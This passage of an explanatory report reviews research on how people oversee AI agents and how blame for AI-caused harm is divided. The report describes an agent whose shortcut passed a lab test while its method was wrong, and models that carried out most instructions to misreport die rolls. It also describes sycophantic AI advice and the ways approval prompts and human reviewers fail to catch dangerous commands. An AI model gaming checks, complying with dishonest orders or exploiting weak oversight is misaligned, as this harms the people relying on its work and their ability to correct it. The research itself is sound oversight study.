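| Faulty suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | .015 |

Participants who picked suggestions at random would have chosen a faulty one 40% of the time, so both groups avoided many of the errors. All participants in both groups noticed during the task that the assistant made mistakes.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning how the assistant worked made it seem more competent, so people relied on it too much. They also suggest that the structural group may have paid more attention to content than to spelling. If so, the extra attention didn't improve their letters, because the raters found no difference between the groups in relevance, flow or tone.

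Native language could also explain the results. English was the native language of 16 of the 24 people in the functional group but only 10 of the 24 in the structural group. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted was no longer significant (*p* = .073). They don't report the same adjustment for errors in the finished letters, where language could matter even more because participants had typed more than half of the text themselves.

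The structural video was also longer, at 8 minutes 54 seconds compared with 3 minutes 58 seconds for the functional one. Both groups then had the same time to write, but the structural group may have been more tired or bored. Five of its 24 members did not correctly say whether the assistant used AI, while everyone in the functional group did. The researchers think these five misread the question, possibly because of the longer video. If so, they might also have missed spelling mistakes.

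Finally, a pilot with eight people found the opposite, with errors in 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted and 11% of those that the structural group accepted. Eight people are far too few to settle the question, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about the main result. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that explaining how an AI system works doesn't reliably improve checking, and weak evidence that it makes checking worse.

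### Knowing how it works and knowing where it fails

The drivers learned which situations the cruise control couldn't handle. The structural video for the letter writers explained how the assistant produced its suggestions, but the video's listed topics did not include the assistant's likely mistakes. A manager could similarly learn how a language model predicts text and still not know that the invoice agent misreads handwritten dates.

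A more successful course combined the two kinds of knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play a language model in training, with examples of how it learns to persuade and manipulate. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. An AI system then tried to get each of the 274 participants to give to charity, hand over money for no stated reason or choose a featured hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role-play than after the video (*p* = .045). If the AI had persuaded half of the control group, it would have persuaded about 37% of the role-play group.

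Resisting persuasion is different from finding errors. The AI persuaded fewer people in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the course may have made people warier in general. Similarly, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) cites experiments in which people who learned the flaws of AI-generated faces became better at spotting those faces, but also more likely to reject real photographs.

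A finance department that trains its managers on the agent's past mistakes should therefore count unnecessary holds as well as errors caught. Suppose 50 of 1,000 memos are faulty, and training raises the share that managers catch from 50% to 70%, so they catch ten more. If training also raises the share of sound invoices they wrongly hold from 2% to 5%, they would delay 28 or 29 more payments to suppliers.

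### Too much to read and too many approvals

An AI agent can take dozens of steps before anyone looks, whereas a driver watches one road and a letter writer reads one sentence at a time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseers must follow long records of plans, tool use and intermediate results, which agents produce faster than anyone can review. If the manager in the finance department spent three minutes on each of 300 memos, the day's work would take 15 hours, however much the manager knew about language models.

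The agent may also keep interrupting to ask for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

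Anthropic used the result to support making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer at work. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest, so fatigue would explain only part of the decline. Still, the true catch rate could be much higher than the measured 13.6% and this safeguard would not be dependable.

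In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but rejected 39% of its plans. Some of the difference must arise because plans are more open to disagreement than routine commands. But the difference also fits the idea that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

A related problem is automation complacency, in which people become less watchful because a system is usually right. One AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks,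 and others found evidence of the fault but misread it.

Experienced programmers also use shortcuts that would miss such faults. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that some treat passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct. This saves time and presumably works when the tests are good. A manager who releases every invoice with a matching order number uses a similar shortcut.

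A firm can still be better off with a more accurate agent, even if the manager becomes complacent. For example, one agent might write 50 faulty memos in 1,000, of which the manager catches half, leaving 25. A better agent might write only ten, but the manager relaxes and catches just one, leaving nine. The firm makes fewer bad payments, but it is now paying someone to read 1,000 memos to catch one fault, and it would be unwise to rely on that person as its main protection against a large error.

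Mitchell and colleagues also worry that overseers lose skill, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which a machine that takes over routine work leaves people with less practice for the difficult cases they still have to handle. Much of their evidence comes from older automation and from self-reports, so it is too early to know how quickly people overseeing AI agents lose skill.

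### Knowledge, observation, control and intervention

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, sets out four conditions for effective oversight of agents. *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do, where it fails and how its controls work. *Observation* means being able to see and interpret its steps as well as its final output. *Control* means being able to direct the agent, for example by restricting which data it can reach. *Intervention* means stepping in soon enough to stop it, redirect it or undo what it has done.

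Intervention depends on the other three. A stop button is useless if the manager can't tell that the agent has attached the wrong order. Passi and Singh think developers have concentrated on intervention, and to some extent control, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving people a usable account of what the agent did. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to find which two US presidential birthplaces lie furthest apart from west to east. Checking how they reached the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words.

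Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps, and Ryo, who led the project, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

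The same thing could happen with an invoice. If the agent attaches the wrong purchase order, but it happens to be for the same amount as the right one, the firm still pays the correct sum. A manager who checks only payments will conclude that the agent can match orders.

A second task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo could check the data quickly by graphing the movement of the left and right legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they didn't, something had gone wrong early in the analysis. This check required knowledge of flies but not of language models. Similarly, an experienced accounts clerk might notice that a supplier never bills in August, without knowing anything about how the agent works.

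Even so, Ryo's check could miss an error. The programming languages Python and MATLAB count from zero and one respectively. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame, but the graph still looks plausible. To catch the mistake, somebody has to know about it and test for it.

The researchers at the laboratory also argued about how much to tell the agent in advance. Minimal instructions left it to choose more of the method, which it could do badly, while very detailed ones meant the researchers were doing much of the work themselves. One researcher worried that detailed instructions might "smuggle a solution" into the test. In Ryo's small trial, the agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions, but the detailed ones cost more to run. A finance department faces a similar choice, since instructions covering every kind of invoice would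 take longer to write than many of the invoices take to process.

### What builders and deployers each have to provide

A manager can't create these conditions alone. Passi and Singh divide the work between builders, who make agents, and deployers, the organisations that use them. They say builders should let users trace each part of an output to the steps behind it, explain what each control does, and show people the information they need for their task instead of everything the agent records. In an approval memo, for example, clicking on "matches order 4471" could open the order with the amounts and dates marked.

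Deployers should secure access to the relevant logs before they adopt an agent, because a supplier may be less helpful after something has gone wrong. They should decide in advance what counts as an incident and who can stop the agent, demand a rerun or challenge its output. The people with these powers also need the time, training and expertise to use them. Without this, Passi and Singh warn, they risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which the next section examines. (Legal duties of oversight come later.)

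The division is sensible, but the evidence behind it is narrow. In the laboratory, researchers tested agents on prepared tasks, expected mistakes and had time to look for them. People in an ordinary office would probably notice fewer. Samir Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, the study based on interviews with developers, and the position paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the agreement among these three works is weaker support than if separate groups had written them.

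Participants in a study by Rismani and colleagues felt in control of a writing assistant whether or not they knew how it worked, mostly because they could ask for suggestions when they wanted them and reject or edit any of them. But they still accepted errors, so a firm shouldn't use a feeling of control to judge whether its oversight works.

### When a second reviewer helps

If one reviewer misses too much, the obvious remedy is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 memos, of which 50 are faulty, and the first reviewer catches half of the faults. The number left after a second review is

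faults left = 50 × 0.5 × *q*

where *q* is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second reviewer also misses. With one reviewer, 25 faults remain. If the second reviewer works independently and also catches half, *q* is 0.5 and about 12 remain. If the second reviewer overlooks exactly the same faults as the first, *q* is 1 and 25 remain, although the firm has paid for two reviews.

Two reviewers can miss the same faults without conferring. Suppose both read only the memo, and 20 of the 50 faults are things it leaves out, such as a changed bank account, so neither reviewer can catch them. If each independently catches 25 of the other 30, about 21 faults remain after both reviews. The second reviewer would help more by reading the invoice and the order instead of the memo.

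In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous commands caught by the testers overlapped with those caught by the automated check. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the automated check's, they would have refused about 16 of these, but they refused only six. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

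A firm can use the overlap between reviewers to estimate how many faults exist, by a method that ecologists use to count fish:

estimated faults = first reviewer's catches × second reviewer's catches ÷ faults that both caught

If each reviewer catches 25 faults and they have 12.5 in common on average, the estimated total is 50, which is correct. But if they catch the same 25, the estimate is only 25, and the firm will believe it has found every fault. Close agreement between reviewers may therefore be a bad sign, and only a different kind of check can show whether it is.

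Reviewers, including AI reviewers, are also less independent when they hear the first opinion before forming their own. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, then discussed their rankings with an AI assistant. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice, apparently because the assistant built on what they had told it. Training people to write better prompts reduced this effect but did not stop their errors from spreading. A manager who asks a second AI model "this one looks fine, doesn't it?" could easily get agreement instead of an independent review.

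Some managers requested extra reviews when they thought an "AI employee" had done the work. Those reviews would catch much more if the firm sent the second reviewer the original documents without the manager's comments.

### Safeguards that work when the reviewer is wrong about the agent

Training can improve a manager's understanding of the agent, but that understanding will still be wrong in places, and an update to the agent can suddenly make it wrong. A firm can test its safeguards by assuming the manager has a particular mistaken belief, such as that the agent always notices when a supplier sends the same invoice twice, and asking which safeguards would still work.

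| Safeguard | What happens to the duplicate invoice | Whose judgement the safeguard still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approves each payment | The manager approves it, seeing no reason to look | The manager's |
| The manager can stop the agent at any time | Nothing, because the manager sees no reason to stop it | The manager's |
| A fixed program blocks any repeated invoice number | The program blocks it, unless the supplier changed the number | That of whoever wrote the rule |
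| A daily limit on payments | The firm may pay it, but the total loss is smaller | That of whoever set the limit |
| Someone plants duplicates to test the review | The firm learns that the manager misses them | That of whoever chose what to plant |
| Someone checks a random sample against the documents and past payments | The firm finds some duplicates and can estimate how many there are | That of the person checking |

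The first two safeguards fail because they rely on the mistaken belief, while the others work because they don't require the manager to suspect anything. Norman's calculator users had a safeguard of this second kind, since they pressed CLEAR out of habit.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several measures that don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, including planted errors, audits, compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the decision. A scheduled break, for example, helps reviewers who haven't noticed they are tired. The researchers collected these ideas from earlier research and didn't test them together on AI agents, so a firm should check that they improve its own results.

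They also suggest monitoring how reviewers behave, for example by tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. A manager who knows the firm is timing reviews can leave each memo open for two minutes without reading it.

Fixed rules need upkeep. Anthropic offers a sandbox for coding agents, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do even if nobody is paying attention, but each new capability needs its own configuration. The invoice department would likewise have to update its rules whenever it added a currency or a new kind of supplier.

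Every safeguard in the table still depends on someone's mental model. The person who writes the rule about duplicates has to think of duplicates, and the person who plants errors will tend to plant familiar ones. If the manager does both jobs and also approves the payments, one misconception can make all three safeguards fail. The firm should give these jobs to different people, ideally including someone who knows the suppliers and someone who knows the software.

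Random sampling needs the least foresight, because nobody has to predict where the agent will fail. In the example with 50 faulty memos in 1,000, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty memo. On average it would include only three, so sampling can't replace the other checks. But if the checker finds a kind of fault that the manager thought the agent never made, the department knows what to add to its rules, its planted errors and the manager's next training session.

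## Whom people blame when an AI system causes harm

If the finance department's safeguards all fail and it pays a fraudulent invoice, people might blame the AI agent, the manager who released the payment, the company that made the agent or the firm as a whole. Whom they blame can affect who gets disciplined and what the firm changes afterwards, but it doesn't settle who is legally liable, which a later section covers.

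Some organisations have blamed the software. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports that in 2020 Stanford Medical Center's priority list for Covid-19 vaccines included some administrators and remote workers but only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. The leadership apologised and blamed the mistake on "very complex algorithms". Some of the doctors who protested also blamed the software, chanting "Algorithm sucks".

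### A fixed amount of blame

In three studies, Joo asked whether people blame an AI system more when it seems to have a mind, and whether they then blame the humans involved less. The data come from January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

In Study 1, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled African Americans as gorillas. They rated the AI's ability to plan, decide and feel, then divided 100 points of responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received 8 points on average, compared with 40 for the programmer and 35 for the company. For each one-point increase in the AI's mind rating, on a seven-point scale, the AI received 3.8 more responsibility points and the company 3.0 fewer.

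Study 2 varied the description of the AI. Some of its 163 participants read about software that decided who got vaccines first. Others read about the same system described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. A second story, about censored news, used the same contrast. This time participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. The person-like description raised ratings of the AI's fault from 2.4 to 3.0. Ratings of the company's fault also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, but this increase was not statistically significant (*p* = .08).

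As in an earlier study, the 101 participants in Study 3 divided 100 points of blame, this time after reading about an AI system that showed violent cartoons to a three-year-old. When the story called the AI "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions, the AI's share rose from 5.8 to 10.2 points and the company's fell from 29.5 to 23.2. Joo used one-tailed tests, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction, and got *p*-values of .04 and .045. The usual two-tailed tests would give about .09 for both, so neither result would be significant.

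Describing an AI as a person therefore increased the blame on it under both formats, though it still received much less than the people and companies involved. Blame on the company fell only when participants had a fixed number of points to divide. A fixed total can produce this result even if nobody thinks better of the company, because it measures

share of blame = 100 × blame for one party ÷ blame for all parties

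Suppose someone rates blame for a bad payment out of 100, giving the firm 80, the manager 60 and the AI agent 10. If they have to divide 100 points among the three in the same proportions, the firm gets 53. They then read a more humanlike description of the agent and raise its blame rating to 30. The firm's share drops to 47, which looks like scapegoating even though they still rate the firm's blame at 80.

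In Joo's Study 3, the AI gained 4.4 points of blame and the company lost 6.3. If participants had taken the AI's extra points from everyone else in proportion, the company would have lost only about 1.4. Some participants may really have excused the company, but with about 50 people in each group, chance could also explain the larger drop.

The study of "AI employees" by Wiles and colleagues also used a 100-point total, so managers who assigned more accountability to the AI had to assign less to somebody else. This format works well for dividing a fixed sum, such as the cost of a lost payment, but less well for blame, because two people can both be entirely at fault.

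### Who chose the method

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) avoided this problem by having people rate each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100. All five studies used versions of one story, in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user called Henry Brown.

In Study 1, Henry asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to rob the bank. On average, the 50 participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and Henry 45. The other studies, with about 160 people each, changed who decided what. The table gives the average blame.

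| Study | Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | User names the method, AI carries it out | 86.7 | 47.4 | |
| 2 | User sets only the goal, AI chooses the method | 49.7 | 73.7 | |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 | |
| 3 | AI names the method, user carries it out | 87.1 | 57.3 | |
| 3 | AI sets only the goal, user chooses the method | 93.9 | 25.9 | |
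| 4 | User names the method, developer ignored a known risk | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| 4 | User sets only the goal, developer skimped on safety tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| 5 | User names the method, AI has two parts | 92.9 | 48.1 (language model), 49.7 (tool) | |
| 5 | User sets only the goal, AI has two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 (language model), 79.3 (tool) | |

When only one party chose to rob a bank, people blamed that party more than the one that set the goal. A manager who tells an invoice agent to clear the backlog by Friday can therefore expect less blame for a bad payment than one who tells it to pay invoices without order numbers.

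People also held humans to a stricter standard. When Henry decided to hack the accounts, he received 94 points, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. The gap was wider when the hacker was only following instructions, with 87 points for Henry and 47 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see a human as free to refuse. That explanation fits most of the results, but the AI received no more blame when it chose both the goal and the method than when it chose only the method, although choosing both gave it much more freedom.

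Mentioning the developer seemed to reduce the blame placed on the user, Henry. When he set only the goal, his blame fell from 49.7 to 36.4 once the story included a developer who had not tested the system properly, while the AI's blame did not change significantly. In the new story, Henry had also gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which ought to have increased his blame. Dividing the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out lowered Henry's blame further, to 28.2, even though his role did not change.

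Participants in these studies did not have to divide a fixed total of blame, so people do sometimes blame one party less because another has appeared. But the studies compared separately recruited groups, whose average age was about 38 in Study 2 and 46 in Study 4. The drop in blame for Henry when the developer appeared was only just significant (*p* = .044), with no correction for the number of tests. A better experiment would randomly assign people to stories with and without the developer and leave out the shopping trip.

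### Verbs in an incident report

Brookings wants policies to avoid phrases such as "AI makes a decision". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested whether this kind of wording changes whom people blame. In the study, 122 students read about Dr. A.I., a medical chatbot whose home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one.

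In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the system "generated" the recommendation, and the text described Dr. A.I. as something a company had designed. Participants rated the AI, the company and the patients separately from 1 to 100. The AI's average rating was almost the same in both versions, at 49.9 and 49.1.

Students with little experience of AI held the system more responsible when the text described it as acting, but more experienced students did not. Petersen and Almor suggest that people who have no mental model of AI take one from the wording, while others already have their own. Half the students rated their experience at 10 out of 100 or less, so "more experienced" is relative here.

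Petersen and Almor also conclude that the agentive wording reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company at every level of experience, especially among the more experienced students. This result comes from a statistical model that accounts for experience. The company's raw average was slightly higher with the agentive wording (72.1) than with the other wording (69.3), so the result needs to be replicated. The experiment gives Brookings' advice modest support at best.

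People may blame an AI system even when they see it as a tool. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared AI-powered warning systems in cars with mechanical ones. People regarded both as mere tools, but thought only the AI-powered systems shared responsibility with the driver.

### Judging oneself and judging others

People who write incident reports were often involved in the incident and may prefer some explanations to others. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024) examined this in three preregistered studies with 1,259 people. Participants judged how bad someone should feel and how much blame that person deserved, on scales from −50 (worst) to 50.

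In the first study, 391 people imagined that they or someone called Alex had chosen an "Assertive" driving style for a self-driving Tesla, which then hit a pedestrian. They rated themselves at −32.6 and Alex at −36.0, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. They also thought the car was somewhat better at sensing and planning when they imagined it was their own.

The second study, with 587 people, concerned a game in which a player divides $10 with a stranger. The player first asks Delphi, an AI adviser on moral questions, whether it would be ethical to keep $8. Delphi's answers could change with details as small as a capital letter, so the researchers had real answers both ways. Among people who read that the player kept $8, the average ratings were:

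| Delphi's answer | Player is the participant | Player is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping $8 is ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Keeping $8 is unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People judged themselves more leniently than they judged others only when the AI had approved the selfish choice. When it had disapproved, they judged themselves more harshly, which Dong and Bocian had not expected. They conclude that people pass responsibility to AI when it suits them. However, in the second study the researchers did not ask participants how responsible Delphi was, but inferred this from whether the player had followed its advice.

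A third study found a similar bias between groups. People rated a selfish player of their own gender at −0.5 and one of the other gender at −7.6 when Delphi had approved the choice. Without any adviser, the ratings were −9.9 and −8.6. (The published test statistics for these two comparisons seem to be the wrong way round, but the averages fit the conclusion.)

None of the three studies included a human adviser. A colleague's approval might have been just as good an excuse, in which case the bias would have little to do with AI. A manager in the finance department could point to the agent's "approve" recommendation after a bad payment, but could just as easily point to a clerk's.

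### Vague instructions

People may also behave differently when they expect they can pass on responsibility. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how people instruct machines when cheating earns them money (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants reported ten die rolls that only they could see, and earned one cent for a reported 1, two for a 2 and so on up to six.

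One study randomly assigned 597 people to report die rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Of those who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. The figure was about 75% among people who had to tell the machine what to report for each number, and about 50% among those who chose example data to train it. Among those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% asked for honest reports. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results were similar among the roughly half who did.

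Köbis and colleagues think this happens because people can turn a dial towards profit without admitting to themselves that they are asking for a lie, which is harder when they have to write "if the die shows 1, report 6". The stakes were only a few cents, however, and vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because there was also a fall to 75% under explicit rules, which surprised the researchers.

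Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated most when they gave the machine only a goal. Carro and Lagnado found that onlookers blame the user less than the AI in the same situation. Together these results are worrying, although Köbis and colleagues did not measure blame. A manager who would never write "ignore missing order numbers" might willingly set a target that the agent can reach only by ignoring them. The firm could reduce this temptation by requiring every target to come with a written list of what the agent must not do to reach it.

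In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By their own description, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though the researchers paid them to comply.

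Adding a sentence to the user's instructions that explicitly banned misreporting was the most effective remedy. Reminding the models of fairness and integrity worked less well. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A firm that replaces clerks with agents should still check whether it is losing people who would have refused an improper order.

### The nearest human

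People can also blame a human too much. Passi and Singh warn about "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, an operator with little control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A manager who has to release 300 payments a day could easily be blamed in this way, because there will be a record of their approval but perhaps not of how little time they had.

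In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people assigned an employee more of the responsibility for a team's mistake when the employee's partner was an AI system rather than a colleague. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with one of these partners. The team then made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story did not say who was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two partners. The employee's share was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner. For example, when the team had falsified clients' financial information, the employee received about 65 points with an AI partner and 51 with a colleague.

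A slider between two parties also fixes the total amount of blame, so every point that participants didn't give the AI had to go to the human. They may have thought the employee equally blameworthy whether working with an AI or a colleague, but thought the AI less blameworthy than the colleague. The studies therefore can't show that working with AI increases the blame a person receives.

The slider is more useful for comparing an AI with a colleague as an excuse. In the fourth study, participants gave themselves 45 points when they imagined working with a colleague and 56 when they imagined working with an AI. They gave another employee, Jo, 55 and 64 points in the same two cases. They were easier on themselves than on Jo by about 10 points with a colleague and 8 with an AI, so the AI was no better an excuse. This is some reason to doubt that the bias Dong and Bocian found is specific to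 AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their result to perceived autonomy, meaning how freely each partner seemed to act. In the study that measured it, autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. Perceived mind did not explain the effect in a later study. Joo found that people blamed a person-like AI more, but that AI, Tony, was described as able to make intentional decisions, which is close to autonomy. The two sets of results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

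One of Carro and Lagnado's stories gives a clearer hint of a crumple zone, because blame had no fixed total. In the version where the AI chose both the goal and the method, Henry had only told it about his political plans and his hope of raising money for a campaign, without asking it to do anything. People still gave him 49 points of blame, as much as when he had asked for money.

None of these studies tests Elish's idea directly, because none varies how much control the human had. An experiment could tell participants that a manager had either ten seconds or ten minutes to check a faulty memo, and either could or could not see the original invoice. If participants blamed the manager who had ten seconds as much as the one who had ten minutes, that would be good evidence of a moral crumple zone.

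### From stories to organisations

In these experiments, people shift blame towards the AI mainly when the story makes clear that it chose the harmful method. Describing the AI as person-like has a smaller effect in the same direction. People shift blame towards the operator when the operator specified the method, and probably also when nobody can tell which of them made the mistake. A firm whose records don't show what its agent did may therefore blame the manager by default.

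People shift blame towards the company when somebody mentions it. In every study here that asked about the company or developer, people blamed it more than the AI. For a finance department, an incident form that offers only "user error" and "AI error" is a bigger risk than people refusing to blame a company. None of the studies asked people to compare a firm that uses an agent with the company that sold it, although this is the dispute a finance department is most likely to have.

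Organisations also assign blame under different conditions from people reading stories. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew exactly what Henry had typed, whereas a real investigator has incomplete logs and witnesses who want to keep their jobs. The participants also had nothing to lose by blaming anyone and never had to work with the person they blamed. Their ratings are better evidence of what people first think than of what a firm decides after its lawyers have read the contract, and they can't show whether the firm would dismiss a manager or stop using a supplier.

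The real cases suggest that an organisation's interests may matter more than the wording in these experiments. Stanford's leaders, who were responsible for the vaccine list, blamed an algorithm. Amazon, which sells AI coding tools, blamed user error for an outage involving its own coding agent. Both explanations were convenient for the organisation that gave them, though two anecdotes can't establish a pattern.

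The finance department could reduce this problem by agreeing on a review form before anything goes wrong. The form would list the agent's supplier, the person who set its permissions, the person who wrote its instructions, the manager who released the payment and whoever decided how many payments the manager had to check. The reviewer would record what each of them knew, what they could have changed and how much time they had, then rate each one's responsibility separately. Nobody would divide the cost of the lost payment until the ratings were finished. Someone from outside the department should fill in the form, because anyone inside it would be rating themselves or a colleague.

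## Who must answer: law and the philosophy of responsibility

Surveys can show whom people would blame for a fraudulent payment, but not whether that person deserves the blame or has to repay the money. Philosophers have debated who deserves blame since well before AI agents existed. Courts decide who has to pay, and so far they have done so without a theory of whether machines have minds.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

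*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule for who is responsible when a machine causes harm, which also covers devices as simple as candles. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Users learn from an operating manual, even an unwritten one, what a device will do, and this gives them control over it and therefore responsibility.

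Machines that learn upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adjusts its own program to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The operator never told it to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the program had changed since installation. Some errors are unavoidable because the lift learns by trial and error.

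The argument has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Some learning machines act in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control.
3. When such a machine causes harm, no other person had the necessary knowledge and control.

So nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for it, and that society can't avoid the problem by giving up the machines. For example, a system that detects lung cancer may be most useful in places with no pathologist, where nobody can check its results.

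Some accidents already happen without anyone being to blame. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, for example, society bears the loss and blames nobody. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

An invoice agent differs from the lift because the language model inside it usually stays the same between updates. But the finance department can't predict what the agent will do with every invoice, so the second premise is plausible for the agent too.

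### Responsibility for choosing to deploy

One reply is that the department didn't have to use the agent. It could not have known which invoice the agent would get wrong, but it could have learned from tests that the agent gets about one in a hundred wrong.

Matthias thinks statistics of this kind don't help in deciding who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work. This is reasonable if the question is who made the executive wait. But the building's owner chose to expose everyone in it to a known risk of waiting, and the statistics show how large that risk was. In a footnote, Matthias similarly allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers.

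In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School apply the same reasoning to law. They would regulate AI by regulating the risks that people and organisations create with it, including "their choices to use AI in the first place."

The reply explains who is responsible for the risk better than it explains who is responsible for the harm. Suppose two firms test the same agent equally well and deploy it, and the agent sends a supplier's money to a fraudster at only one of them. Both firms made the same choice, so it is hard to say that one chose worse. One supplier has still not been paid, even though neither firm did anything wrong if the risk was worth taking.

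### Responsibility held by the firm

Another reply is that the firm itself can be responsible even when no individual in it is. Suppose three managers must decide whether to deploy the agent, and agree to do so only if it is accurate and the fraud controls are adequate.

| Manager | Is the agent accurate enough? | Are the fraud controls adequate? | Should the firm deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
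| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm's procedure is to vote on the first two questions, it will deploy the agent, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. It would be odd to blame those two for the decision, and hardly fairer to put all the blame on the third, who favoured deployment. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use puzzles like this to argue that a group can make judgements that are not simply those of its members, and that it can be responsible for acting on them. The firm had the information, could have decided otherwise, and can change its procedure.

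This works well when the relevant knowledge existed but was spread among several people. It works less well against Matthias, who describes behaviour that nobody could have predicted. Pooling everything its staff know wouldn't let a firm predict such behaviour. The firm can be responsible for deploying the agent anyway, but that repeats the first reply with the firm in place of a person.

Staff may also stop feeling responsible if "the firm" answers for everything. But a firm can be responsible alongside its managers, so holding the firm responsible doesn't excuse a manager who ignored a warning.

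### A duty to answer without fault

A third reply is that someone can owe an explanation for a harm without having done anything wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into an account of how people should oversee AI agents.

Their example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It handles dozens of messages an hour, so checking each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Monthly statistics would be too coarse, because the agent might gradually cut a student off from supervision by declining low-priority meetings, without any single refusal looking wrong.

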